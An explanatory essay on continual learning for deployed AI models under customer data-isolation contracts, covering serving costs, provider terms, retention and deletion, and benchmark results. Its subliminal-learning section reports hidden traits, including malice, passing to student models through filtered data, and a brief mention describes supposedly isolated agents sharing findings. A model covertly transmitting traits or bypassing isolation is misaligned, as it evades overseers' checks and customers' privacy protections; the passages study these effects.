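For the rest, developers can clone Slack, Gmail and other common office software, and let thousands of copies of a model practise in these simulated workplaces. Patel says cloning is slow, laborious work now, but expects it to become much faster as AIs become able to write faithful clones themselves. Clones won't help much where the result depends on how the world responds, as in a court case, because nobody can replay the case many times to find out which argument won it.

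Using volunteers' sessions does stretch the first premise, because the update would contain something derived from customer data. By the test in the previous section, this is a small amount of pooling. But it would take nothing from the customers who kept their data apart, and the argument only needs their isolation to stay intact. The provider is also looking for something narrower than the lessons themselves, such as whether a rule makes the AI store too much trivia, and it could probably find that out from a few dozen workplaces.

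It therefore seems that a provider can build a working learning rule without customer data. It is less certain that this rule would be as good as one built with every customer's records. None of these experiments measured the difference, which would probably be small in office and software work and larger in settings that the provider's staff, volunteers and simulations hardly cover, such as hospital wards.

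### The cost of separate weights

Even if the update contains no customer data, it may be expensive to run. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and all the streams that use the same weights can share one fetch. With private weights, the expense of each fetch is split only among one customer's streams.

Patel's figure of 2,400 streams for DeepSeek V3 comes from comparing two times. A set of study cards called *Reiner Pope* gives the derivation. The cards are named after the chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, who explained the economics of running models in an interview with Patel. For B streams, the calculations take B × N(active) / F, where N(active) is the number of weights that each token uses and F is the chip's calculating speed. Fetching the weights takes N(total) / M, where M is the speed of the memory. The chip wastes neither resource when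 the two are equal, which gives

B = (F / M) × (N(total) / N(active))

F / M is about 300 on modern hardware. According to the cards, DeepSeek V3 uses an eighth of its weights for each token, so B = 300 × 8 = 2,400. This calculation leaves out the memory used by each stream's context.

By the same arithmetic, with 200 instances on a busy morning, the accounting firm would pay about 12 times as much per token for a private copy of such a model as it does when sharing. The hospital, with 50 instances, would pay about 48 times as much. A single stream uses only an eighth of the model's weights, which limits its cost per token to around 300 times the shared cost. That is consistent with Patel's rough estimate of a hundredfold or more for a lone user.

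Adapters avoid most of this extra loading, because the chip can still fetch the base weights once for everyone. The rank-8 adapter described earlier is 1/256 the size of the table it modifies. If a hundred customers with 24 streams each shared a batch, and every table had an adapter of that size, fetching all the customers' adapters would add about 40 percent to the weights the chip has to load. A hundred private models would multiply the load by a hundred. Adapters help less when the customers are individuals, because 2,400 people with one stream each would need adapters totaling more than nine times the size of the base weights. Test-time training as Tandon and colleagues propose it would generally add more to the load than small adapters, since each customer would need private copies of whole layers.

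The training also costs money. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation took about two and a half times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, and four times as long. A customer might recover some of that cost, because a model already trained on its business has less text to process. Engram's founders say that their adapters can answer some questions using 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, though this is a seller's estimate for favourable cases.

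Large organisations would therefore probably get weight-level learning first. Only a very big customer, such as EY with its 75,000 tax professionals, could hope to keep a full private model in steady use. Adapters suit a much wider range of customers. Engram's founders are starting with teams, through partners such as Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey, because teams have built up years of fairly orderly documents. Adapters need direct access to a model's weights, which is simplest with open models. A customer that rents a closed model would have to wait for the provider to offer the service or to give a firm like Engram access. The accounting firm is too small for a private model but big enough for an adapter. A dentist with one or two streams would probably have to rely on better notes for some time.

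## What data isolation forbids and what it permits

A provider might have a learning rule ready that the accounting firm can afford, but be unable to use it because the firm's contract bans training on its ledgers. The large providers' standard business terms all contain a ban of this kind. The second premise holds only if these bans stop learned content from moving between customers but still let each customer's system learn.

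### The wording of the bans

Anthropic's ban is in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, with an exception in its *Service Specific Terms*. OpenAI's ban is in its services agreement, and the 2026 wording is quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's enterprise privacy page covers tuned models. Google's ban is in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, and Microsoft's is on its privacy page for the models it sells through Foundry. *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a 2024 copy of Google's terms with Japanese notes, gives the customer sole access to tuned Google models.

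| Provider | Words of the ban | What it covers, read literally | Who may use a model tuned on one customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "may not train models on Customer Content from Services" | Any model, with an exception for tuning services | The customer, since the training must be "solely for Customer's use" |
| OpenAI | "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" | Any improvement to the service, unless the customer explicitly agrees | The customer ("yours alone to use") |
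| Google Cloud | will not "train or fine-tune any AI/ML models" | Any model, unless the customer permits or instructs it | The customer, under the 2024 terms |
| Microsoft | "NOT used to train any generative AI foundation models" | Shared models, unless the customer permits or instructs it | The customer ("available exclusively for your use") |

Only Microsoft's training ban is limited to shared models. Read alone, Anthropic's would forbid even an adapter that nobody but the firm used. Anthropic then exempts fine-tuning and "other forms of model customization", which ought to be wide enough for an adapter that retrains every night on the day's ledgers. (It isn't quite clear which ban the exemption lifts, since the commercial terms also forbid customers to train competing models. But Anthropic could hardly sell a tuning service that its own terms prohibited.)

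A customer's weights may change only if someone at the firm asks for it, which could be as simple as ticking a box. A provider therefore can't add weight-level learning to every customer's system at once, the way it ships a new base model.

OpenAI's wording is the broadest because it covers improvements to the service, which a company can make without changing the model's weights. If the hospital's sessions showed that one line of the system prompt confused the model, OpenAI could not use them to rewrite the prompt for everybody. It could rewrite the prompt if the pharmacists complained to OpenAI, because the May 2025 version of its agreement, like Anthropic's terms, lets the company use feedback freely.

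Confidentiality terms keep the firm's notes from the hospital. A ban on training wouldn't, since copying a file is not training. Anthropic treats everything a customer sends and receives as confidential, and may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Copying the firm's note about scaffolding deposits into another customer's store would break those terms. A customer's exclusive right to its tuned model likewise rules out averaging the hospital's adapter into a shared one, even if the provider copies no discharge letters. In the commitment ConductAtlas quotes, OpenAI explicitly says it does not use customers' tuned models to train other models.

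### When the provider keeps nothing

Some customers have a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider processes each request and then discards it. This can obstruct learning even when nothing is pooled across customers, because somebody has to store what the system learns.

According to OpenAI's documentation, plain requests to a model can run on these terms, but stored conversations, agents, searchable document stores and fine-tuning jobs can't. OpenAI keeps the data from these functions until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has zero retention switched on. A hospital with zero retention would therefore have to waive it for the functions that let its system learn, or store the system's notes itself and send them with each request.

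The AI researcher Will Brown argued in June 2026 that zero retention and weight-level learning are compatible only on the customer's own hardware. One good reason to agree is that models sometimes reproduce text from their training, so a provider that stores an adapter trained on a hospital's discharge letters has arguably retained part of those letters. If the hospital runs an open model on its own machines, the provider has nothing to retain.

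But training and storage can happen in different places. Self-distillation needs the session's context and the model's answer only while the training step runs. The provider could run that step in temporary memory, save the new adapter to storage the hospital controls, and erase its own copy. It could then load the adapter again the next morning. A model that updates as it reads needs no saved transcript. Parts of this arrangement already exist. One of OpenAI's forms of zero retention requires customers to set up storage they control, and Microsoft keeps tuning data inside the customer's cloud account, where the customer can hold the encryption key.

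The provider would still lack old sessions, which it might want for rehearsal or to stop the model forgetting, but the hospital has its own records and could send them again. Brown's claim therefore fits OpenAI's current products, which don't offer fine-tuning with zero retention, but it is too strong as a claim about what is technically possible. The hospital needs to control where the learned content is stored, which it can do without owning the chips.

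Zero retention may also become harder to get with the most capable models. Anthropic can designate models as "Covered Models" and keep their inputs and outputs for safety reviews, regardless of any earlier agreement about retention. OpenAI reserves a similar right for particular customers. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that would let it watch for risky activity while discarding the data. Text that a provider keeps for safety reviews doesn't help the hospital's system learn.

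### Deletion, and walls inside one customer

Anthropic must destroy a customer's confidential information promptly on request, apart from backups and anything the law requires it to keep. The 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement gave OpenAI thirty days after a contract ended to delete the customer's content. These duties clearly cover notes. It is less clear whether they cover an adapter, because Anthropic's definition of customer content includes inputs, outputs and tuning data but leaves out the tuned model. An adapter trained on a firm's working habits is probably still confidential information, since that term includes anything a party would reasonably understand to be confidential. If so, the firm can have the adapter destroyed, along with whatever the system had learned in its weights.

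Deleting part of what a system has learned is harder. Suppose the building contractor leaves the accounting firm in October and wants every trace of its records removed. Somebody can delete the scaffolding note in a minute. But if the contractor's ledgers helped to train an adapter in March, seven months of later training have built on the result. The firm can remove their influence exactly by restoring February's adapter and repeating those seven months of training without the contractor's records, but only if it has kept all its other clients' sessions. Discarding sessions quickly therefore protects privacy in one way but makes exact deletion from the weights harder.

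A firm that expects such requests would do better to keep facts about clients in notes and train only general habits into the weights. In *Continual Learning*, Karanam recommends a similar split for another reason. He co-founded Trajectory, a start-up that sells tools for this kind of learning. He argues that a fact such as a company's delisting belongs in the context, and a lesson such as how to use a tool that keeps failing belongs in the model.

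Customers also restrict access to data internally. Frontier Tuning requires staff who use an adapter to have access to the data it was trained on. Few hospital employees may read both psychiatric and maternity records, so hardly anyone could use an adapter trained on letters from every department. The hospital would probably train an adapter for each department instead. If its 50 instances were spread evenly over ten departments, each adapter would learn from five instances. The accounting firm would face the same problem if it audited two rivals.

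Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, affiliated companies could share a single workspace or buy separately and get separate ones. A corporate group's purchasing decisions therefore partly determine how much experience counts as one customer's.

### How lessons still cross between customers

Data isolation controls what leaves a customer, but it doesn't prevent lessons from other customers coming in. In Anthropic's Development Partner Program, a customer can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic train models on the data the customer submits. OpenAI has similar settings. If the next base model is trained on this data, every customer receives what it learned, including a hospital that has shared nothing.

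Another gap comes from treating each contract as one customer. Suppose 300 dental practices use a booking assistant from a software company, which rents its model from Anthropic. Anthropic's customer is the software company. Anthropic's terms let customers build products for their own users, so a model tuned for the company could serve all 300 practices. Only the company's contracts with the practices can require it to keep their data apart.

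When Karanam was speaking to companies of this kind, an interviewer asked how their products could learn if their clients forbade training on client data. Karanam described sampling the data to learn its general characteristics, generating artificial examples, and checking that they match the real data. The model trains only on the artificial examples.

A provider that tried this with its customers' work might comply with a term that only bans training on customer content, since an invented invoice is not a customer's invoice. It would not comply with OpenAI's wording, because studying the hospital's letters to make better training data still uses them to improve the service. Microsoft separately promises not to improve its products with customer data unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic's confidentiality clause probably has the same effect. The breadth of these terms matters because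 artificial data can pass on what a customer has learned. If the hospital had worked out a better order for its checks before discharge, any model could learn that order from a thousand invented cases that followed it.

Even the broad bans don't cover usage statistics. OpenAI classes usage statistics, billing information and support requests as "system data", separate from customer content. A provider might notice that calls to one accounting package often fail, build a practice copy of the package, and train the next base model on it, without collecting any customer's ledger. This is still pooling by the test given earlier, because different failures at customers would have led to different weights for everyone.

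Evaluations can also pass on information from customers, but very little. If a provider tests N candidate models on problems from consenting customers and releases the one with the best score, the choice carries at most log₂ N bits of information about those problems. Choosing from 1,024 candidates passes on at most 10 bits. Doing so every week for a year passes on at most 520 bits, about 65 characters of plain text. This process could favour a model that is better at medicine, but it couldn't teach the model a hospital's procedures.

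Technical barriers can also fail. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had shared findings with one another.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering confidential facts out of artificial data may not remove everything the model that generated it has learned. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training.

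A second experiment used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a common starting point matters. Let Δ be a small change that training has made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of how much each output responds to each weight at the shared starting point. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, and training measures the gap by squared error, then the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's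 own change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. It usually moves at least partly in the same direction.

All the models in one provider's fleet share a base model, so they meet this condition. But one customer's model would also have to be trained to imitate text that another customer's model had written. The contracts stop the provider from arranging this, since the bans cover outputs as well as inputs. It could still happen through ordinary correspondence. If the hospital's system writes to the accounting firm, the firm's system receives the letter as part of its own work.

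Whether the hospital's letter passes anything on would depend on the learning rule. In self-distillation, the model trains on its own answers, and the letter would serve only as context. Cloud and colleagues found that placing the teacher's examples in a model's context window, without training on them, did not pass on the trait. A model that updates as it reads would be more exposed, because it trains on predicting every token of the letter. Even then, the owl experiment used 10,000 examples from one teacher and went through them ten times, whereas a firm's mail comes from many writers. A liking for owls is also a general disposition, which is very different from a specific rule about refundable deposits.

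In a more plausible case, a customer agrees to share, and the provider uses that customer's tuned model to write artificial training data for the next base model. A filter that removes names and figures would protect the customer's secrets, but it could miss a disposition that the tuned model had picked up.

### Rewards for letting a provider train

Contracts prevent less pooling when more customers agree to it, and providers may come to want that agreement badly. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects that if real use becomes the main way models improve, providers will use the "carrots and sticks" described earlier, subsidizing customers who share and denying the best models to those who refuse. Goodwill alone would probably not persuade enough customers to share, because a hospital that refuses still benefits from a base model trained on data from those who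 agreed.

Modest incentives for customers to share data already exist. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations can get up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and up to ten million on smaller ones. Customers who share their evaluations get up to seven free runs a week, and those who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning pay less to run the resulting models.

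These offers would bring in little of the work that matters most here. Enterprise customers can't share their ordinary inputs and outputs, and those with zero retention can't share anything. OpenAI also asks participants to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which excludes most ledgers and every discharge letter. It doesn't reserve its best models for customers who share, and the free tokens apply to models up to GPT-5.6, although the company already sells GPT-6.

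None of the four providers' standard terms require customers to consent to training in order to use a model. Anthropic's Covered Models come closest to Patel's stick, since customers have to accept data retention to use them, but the retention is for safety reviews, not training. They show that a provider can attach data conditions to particular models. Anthropic can also change its commercial terms on thirty days' notice, though not retroactively. If customers' experience became valuable enough, providers could weaken data isolation through new terms that customers accepted, without breaking a promise.

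### A narrower second premise

Ordinary training bans can fairly be described as blocking only pooling, but zero retention, deletion duties and internal walls also restrict what a system can learn from a single customer's work. Some pooling is still possible with consent or in forms that the contracts don't cover. A customer's system may learn from that customer's own work provided that the customer asks for it and lets the learned content be stored somewhere. The accounting firm can meet both conditions with an ordinary contract. A hospital that insists on zero retention would have to store the learned content itself. It could receive the same update as the firm, but its system would learn nothing from it until the hospital had somewhere to keep the results.

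## What one customer's experience can teach

Even if the hospital can store what its system learns, it might have too little experience for the system to learn much. The main reason for doubt is that models in training are, according to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples. A developer can accept that when it trains a model once for billions of sessions, but no accounting firm produces a million times the examples that a trainee accountant needs. Patel thinks this inefficiency is why products such as Cursor's have had to learn one thing from millions of users.

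Models learn much more efficiently from text in the context window than from text they are trained on, but the window takes a lot of memory. Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, which uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its window. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on (70 billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion). The window therefore uses about 35 million times as much memory per token, which makes it good for learning something quickly but bad for storing years of work.

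Patel is right that one session contains too little to train on. But the third premise is about everything a customer does, and the accounting firm's two hundred instances might finish more than a thousand ledgers in a week, many of them similar.

### Puzzles that return

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested both notes and weights on as much experience as one user might produce. It used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The learner sees a grid and has to produce the matching output.

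One user's stream has 25 of these tasks, each appearing eight times, for a total of 200 instances. Software generates a new grid every time, so the learner can reuse a rule it has worked out but not an old answer. A few tasks are active at a time, and each disappears for a while before coming back, much as a client's accounts do.

The learner has a budget of 16 points. It can request a demonstration, which is another grid with its solution, or submit an answer and find out only whether it is right. Each demonstration and each wrong answer uses one point, with a limit of eight of each. A learner that never finds the answer loses all 16 points. One that requests three demonstrations, gets one answer wrong and then succeeds has used 4 points, or 25 percent of its budget.

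After the stream, the researchers freeze the learner and set two tests of 100 instances each. One has new grids for the 25 tasks that the learner has seen, and the other has 100 tasks that it has never seen. They also run a wiped copy, which loses everything it has learned before each instance. If U is the average share of the budget that the learner uses, and U₀ is the share that its wiped copy uses, then

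saving = (U₀ − U) / U₀

In one case the learner used 36.0 percent of its budget on the seen tasks and its wiped copy used 84.0 percent, so the saving was 48.0 / 84.0 = 0.57. The saving would be 0 for a learner that had gained nothing and 1 for one that solved every instance at the first attempt without help.

The small model in the table is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. The stronger one is GLM-5.3 Flash. The savings between −0.01 and 0.07 are too small to distinguish from chance.

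| Learner | Saving on seen tasks | Saving on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Small model, with software that stores a tested program for each task | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Stronger model, its own notes with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Small model, trained adapter, one user | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Small model, one adapter shared by two users | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Small model, one adapter shared by four users | 0.51 | 0.39 |

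Notes did badly at first because the model rarely saw the right one. Without guidance, the stronger model saved only 0.25 on seen tasks. It had written a rule for every task, but prime-agent, the program that ran it, showed it only six notes per instance and picked them before the model knew which task was coming. The model saw the right rule on 40 of the 154 times a task came back. The expert guidance was to write a program for each task, test it on the demonstrations, save it and reuse it, which raised the saving to 0.74. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, saved between 0.62 and 0.72 with such guidance in three different agent programs, and nothing measurable when it used those programs unmodified.

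The puzzles were the same with and without guidance, so what had been missing was a good learning rule, which a provider can supply. But guidance alone had no measurable effect on the small model. It saved 0.34 only when the stronger model also wrote its notes for it.

Only training measurably improved results on unseen tasks. No set of notes did, because a program that solves one puzzle generally doesn't solve another. In training, the small model played each game itself, and at each step GLM wrote the move it would have made. The small model's adapter was then adjusted to imitate those moves. The model solved between 13 and 26 of the 100 unseen tasks each time it took the test before training, and between 47 and 52 afterward.

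Some of this improvement came from learning to operate prime-agent, since the untrained model had solved more puzzles without the program than with it. GLM had also read a page of playing advice before choosing its moves. When Lenton and colleagues showed that page to the untrained small model, it saved 0.09 on unseen tasks, roughly a third of what training saved. The rest of the improvement looks like real skill at puzzles of this type.

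### How far the puzzle result goes

An adapter learned something transferable from only two hundred instances, which is encouraging for the third premise because the accounting firm's system could get through that many jobs in a day. But GLM provided about a hundred worked moves for every puzzle, roughly 21,000 in all. These came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times what the small model's context window could hold. The firm's system would have less detailed guidance to learn from, since no partner comments on every step of every ledger.

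A provider could use its best model to teach a smaller one in the same way, but its best model has no stronger model to imitate. Lenton and colleagues also tried two other training methods, but neither worked reliably. Reinforcement learning from wins and losses stalled after a few early wins. In self-distillation, with GLM's move as the added context, the small model often mistook that move for one it had already made, and it played worse after training than before.

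The unseen tasks were also very similar to the seen ones. All 400 puzzles from which the streams were drawn can be built from a library of 160 elementary operations, such as shifting an object or filling cells, and the unseen puzzles use many of the same operations as the seen ones. For the accounting firm, the equivalent would be getting better at the ledger of an unfamiliar kind of client, which would be a much smaller step than learning to write discharge letters.

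With two or four users, each user had 25 tasks of their own, and one adapter learned from all of them. The saving on unseen tasks rose from 0.29 with one user to 0.40 with two, and was about the same with four, at 0.39. The users could be separate customers or colleagues at one firm, so these results are also relevant to what a larger customer could learn alone.

Lenton and colleagues suspected that their training schedule had stopped too early to use all of the four users' games. When they trained a new adapter on all of those games at once, the saving reached 0.46, but doing the same with one user's games brought no improvement. More users meant both more games and more kinds of puzzle, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of variety and quantity.

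One user's stream ran short of new lessons. In its second half, only 10 of 100 training rounds changed the adapter, compared with nearly a third of the rounds when there were four users. Similarly, a customer whose work consists of the same few jobs might get most of the available improvement early, while one with many departments could keep seeing gains for longer.

The adapters showed no measurable forgetting, but each round of training reused every earlier game. A customer could do the same only if it kept its old sessions.

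### Office work that repeats

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests an agent that keeps notes while doing simulated customer service for a bank. The agent talks to a customer, looks up the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and changes records in a database. It attempts each of 97 tasks four times, starting a new conversation each time, and writes a lesson for its memory after each attempt. In one version it finds out only whether it succeeded, and in another it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure, as an employee might after a colleague has sorted out the problem.

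Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without memory, 10.3 percent when it learned from verdicts, and 17.0 percent when it learned from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8 percent without memory to 39.7 percent with corrections. It improved over the four rounds, solving 26 tasks in the first and 48 in the last.

Those gains are large for models whose weights never changed, but they came from repeating the same 97 tasks. The models tried every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round the memory held lessons from nearly all of them. Yet first attempts went no better than they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. A real bank's cases probably have more in common, but its corrections, unlike the perfect ones in the experiment, would sometimes be late or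 wrong. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

The notes were useful to other models too. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 percent of attempts when it read the notes from Claude's run, and Claude succeeded in 31.4 percent when it read Mistral's. A customer that learns through notes could therefore keep much of the benefit when its provider replaces the base model, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained on.

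*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses tests designed so that general knowledge helps as little as possible. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews, where the tables have obscure names and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. The agent scores better if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tests cover software, sales forecasts, disease outbreaks, radio signals and poker.

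Each system's gain is its improvement over the same system without memory, as a share of the improvement that was possible. A system that scored 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. The best result, 25.4 percent, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory system, just the full history of its work in the context window. When the same model kept its own notepad instead, it gained 18.2 percent. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, cost the most to run and gained 8.6 percent with GPT-5.4, compared with 20.1 percent for the same model with its full history.

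Notes lose information, and the agents tended to hold on to early mistakes even after feedback had contradicted them. But keeping everything is practical only because these tests are short, with 90 instances at most. A year of ledgers would not fit in the context window. Results also varied widely by type of work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, achieved 65 percent of the possible improvement in sales forecasting and 44 percent with the database, while no system learned much from the disease studies. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights.

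The assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one professional role, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one series, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes that affect the company's product, then uses the list to test patches, and finally writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, completed 42.2 percent of the 600 assignments. With feedback after a failure and one chance to revise, it completed 47.7 percent, and it finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 series.

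Across 17 systems, feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain doesn't measure how much they learned from experience, because a second attempt helps even an agent that remembers nothing afterwards. To isolate learning, researchers would have to compare each system with a copy whose memory they reset before every task. The exam shows that agents still have a lot of room to improve at professional work.

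### When the work changes

The accounting firm does audits in one season and tax returns in another, and learning one kind of work can make an agent worse at the other. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash several kinds of work in blocks of 50 tasks. Three methods updated the notes, instructions or software around the frozen model. After the last block, the researchers tested the agent on every kind of work it had done. Accuracy started at about 62 percent, and the three methods raised it by an average of only 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points.

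The gains were much larger while the work stayed the same. In one sequence, the first block of requests left out details the agent needed, so the right response was to ask for them. With the method that rewrites its standing instructions, the agent learned to ask more often, and its accuracy on such requests rose by 15.5 points. In the next block, every request was complete and the agent lost marks for unnecessary questions. It rewrote its instructions to act immediately, and when it returned to incomplete requests, only 2.5 points of the original gain remained.

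Storing each lesson separately didn't solve this. The two kinds of request were worded so similarly that the agent retrieved a lesson about complete requests for 52 percent of the incomplete ones. The accounting firm could reduce the problem by keeping separate notes or adapters for audits and tax returns, but each would be built from less experience.

### Companies that train on their own material

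*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) describes how Thomson Reuters retrained all the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for work in law, tax and journalism. This was much more extensive than the simple LoRA tuning that damaged its models' other abilities. The company mixed general material into the training to protect the model's existing skills.

| Tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Law, average | 73.3 | 78.4 |
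| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| General abilities, average | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |

The rise in general abilities is notable because people usually worry that specialised training makes a model worse at everything else. But about three-quarters of the rise came from the tests on long documents, which are central to legal work. The company's researchers describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, although factual accuracy and robustness also fell.

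The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole development cost about $40 million. Lorica adds that the company had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion tokens of its own content, and that it used this content to build a training mixture of 200 billion tokens. Even so, the model handles only 5 to 10 percent of the work in the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, mostly reviewing contracts in bulk. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of the rest.

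Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has used less than a tenth of its content for this kind of training, so the model could improve further. But a publisher's archive, which editors have organised over decades, is very different from an ordinary customer's session logs. The project is good evidence that one organisation's material can improve a large model, but weak evidence that a learning rule could do the same by itself at an accounting firm.

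Thomson Reuters also argues that training on its content produces gains that access to the content alone does not. That is a seller's claim, but C3 AI's experience is consistent with it, since models that could look up C3's documentation still failed most of C3's coding tests. C3 now trains its own model, Narwhal, for its programming system and customer support. According to Lorica, a small data-science group did this, so such projects don't always need a budget like Thomson Reuters'. But C3 has repeated the process across five generations as better open models appeared, and a customer with portable notes could avoid part of that expense.

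Frontier Tuning improved results far more for Microsoft's human-resources department than retraining did for Thomson Reuters, but the two results measure different things. A general model may fail at a company's internal procedures because it doesn't know them, so a little training can make a huge difference. The same model already knows a great deal of law, so legal training may have less to add.

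### Local knowledge and general skill

Local knowledge is true or useful for only one customer, like the rule about the building contractor's deposits or the meaning of an obscure column in a database. General skill would be useful to every customer. The gains at the simulated bank were almost entirely local, and most of the gains in Microsoft's human-resources department probably were too. In the puzzle experiment, a program that solved a returning task corresponded to local knowledge, and the saving on unseen tasks was closest to general skill.

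There is good evidence, from several models and kinds of work, that one customer can supply a lot of local knowledge. Notes are often enough for an AI to learn it. Customers would care about these gains, because much of what makes an accountant more valuable in her second year is knowing the firm and its clients.

But local knowledge can fix only the mistakes caused by lacking it. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier test of the banking tasks in which researchers put the documents needed for each task straight into the model's instructions. Even then, the best models solved only about 40 percent of the tasks. The remaining failures presumably came from weaknesses in reasoning, planning or handling the conversation, which knowing the bank's rules would not fix.

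There is much less evidence that one customer's experience can improve general skill. The small puzzle-solver had a stronger model to copy, and Thomson Reuters had its archive, its experts and $40 million. Neither case involved training a leading commercial model on an ordinary customer's daily work. Such a model has already practised reasoning and planning on far more varied problems than any one firm could give it. It would therefore probably gain less general skill from the firm's work than the small model gained from its puzzles.

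The third premise is therefore well supported if "large gains in capability" means doing a particular customer's recurring work much better. After a year of learning alone, the accounting firm's system could know how every regular client's books work and rarely repeat a mistake a partner had corrected. With a trained adapter, it might also handle a new client's books somewhat better. It would probably still need the provider's next base model to become much better at reasoning about problems nobody at the firm had met.

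## What merging adds and what it costs

A provider improves its base models' reasoning partly by training them on more varied problems, and few sources of problems are as varied as its customers' daily work. If contracts keep each customer's work separate, the shared model learns nothing from it. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls this a waste, because AI companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for users, and that computing does almost nothing to improve the models. How much of this waste a provider could avoid by pooling depends on the method and on how similar its customers are.

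### Why identical copies can share so fast

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued in lectures since 2023 that copies of one model can share knowledge far faster than people can. People share it mostly through language, and a sentence carries only about a hundred bits. The listener must then work out what to change in a brain wired differently from the speaker's. Two copies of a model have the same weights in the same places, so a change that helps one can be copied directly into the other. Thousands of copies could each study something different, and every copy would end up with what all of them had learned.

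The adapter described earlier holds 65,536 numbers for a single table of weights. At 16 bits each, that is about a million bits, as much information as ten thousand sentences. This is the most it can hold, and an adapter trained on a week of ledgers may contain much less useful information.

The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the error of copy i on its own work, when all M copies have the weights θ. Then

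(1/M) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ) = ∇[(1/M) Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient, defined earlier. The left side averages the copies' separate gradients. The right side is the gradient for one model that had done all the work itself. The two are equal, so copies that average their gradients after every step learn exactly what that one model would have learned. Developers already train large models this way, with many chips working on different text.

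The equation holds only while every copy has the same weights θ. If the firm's copy and the hospital's copy learn separately for a month, their weights will differ, and averaging their changes may not preserve what either copy learned. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for copies that constantly share updates, and much weaker when contracts keep the copies separate until a later merge.

### One training run on everyone's sessions

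The most direct way to pool is to collect the sessions in one place and train one model on them. The new information in those sessions is in what users and tools send back. Training on the model's own unedited output changes nothing on average, because the model is already the best predictor of that output.

Cursor Tab, the edit-suggesting model mentioned earlier, learns from one of the simplest signals of this kind: whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

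0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a model that maximises reward speaks up only when it expects acceptance at least a quarter of the time. The method needs reactions to the current model, because reactions to an older version would push the weights in the wrong direction. Cursor therefore releases a new version, gathers reactions and prepares the next training step, all within two hours. At 400 million requests a day, about 33 million arrive in two hours.

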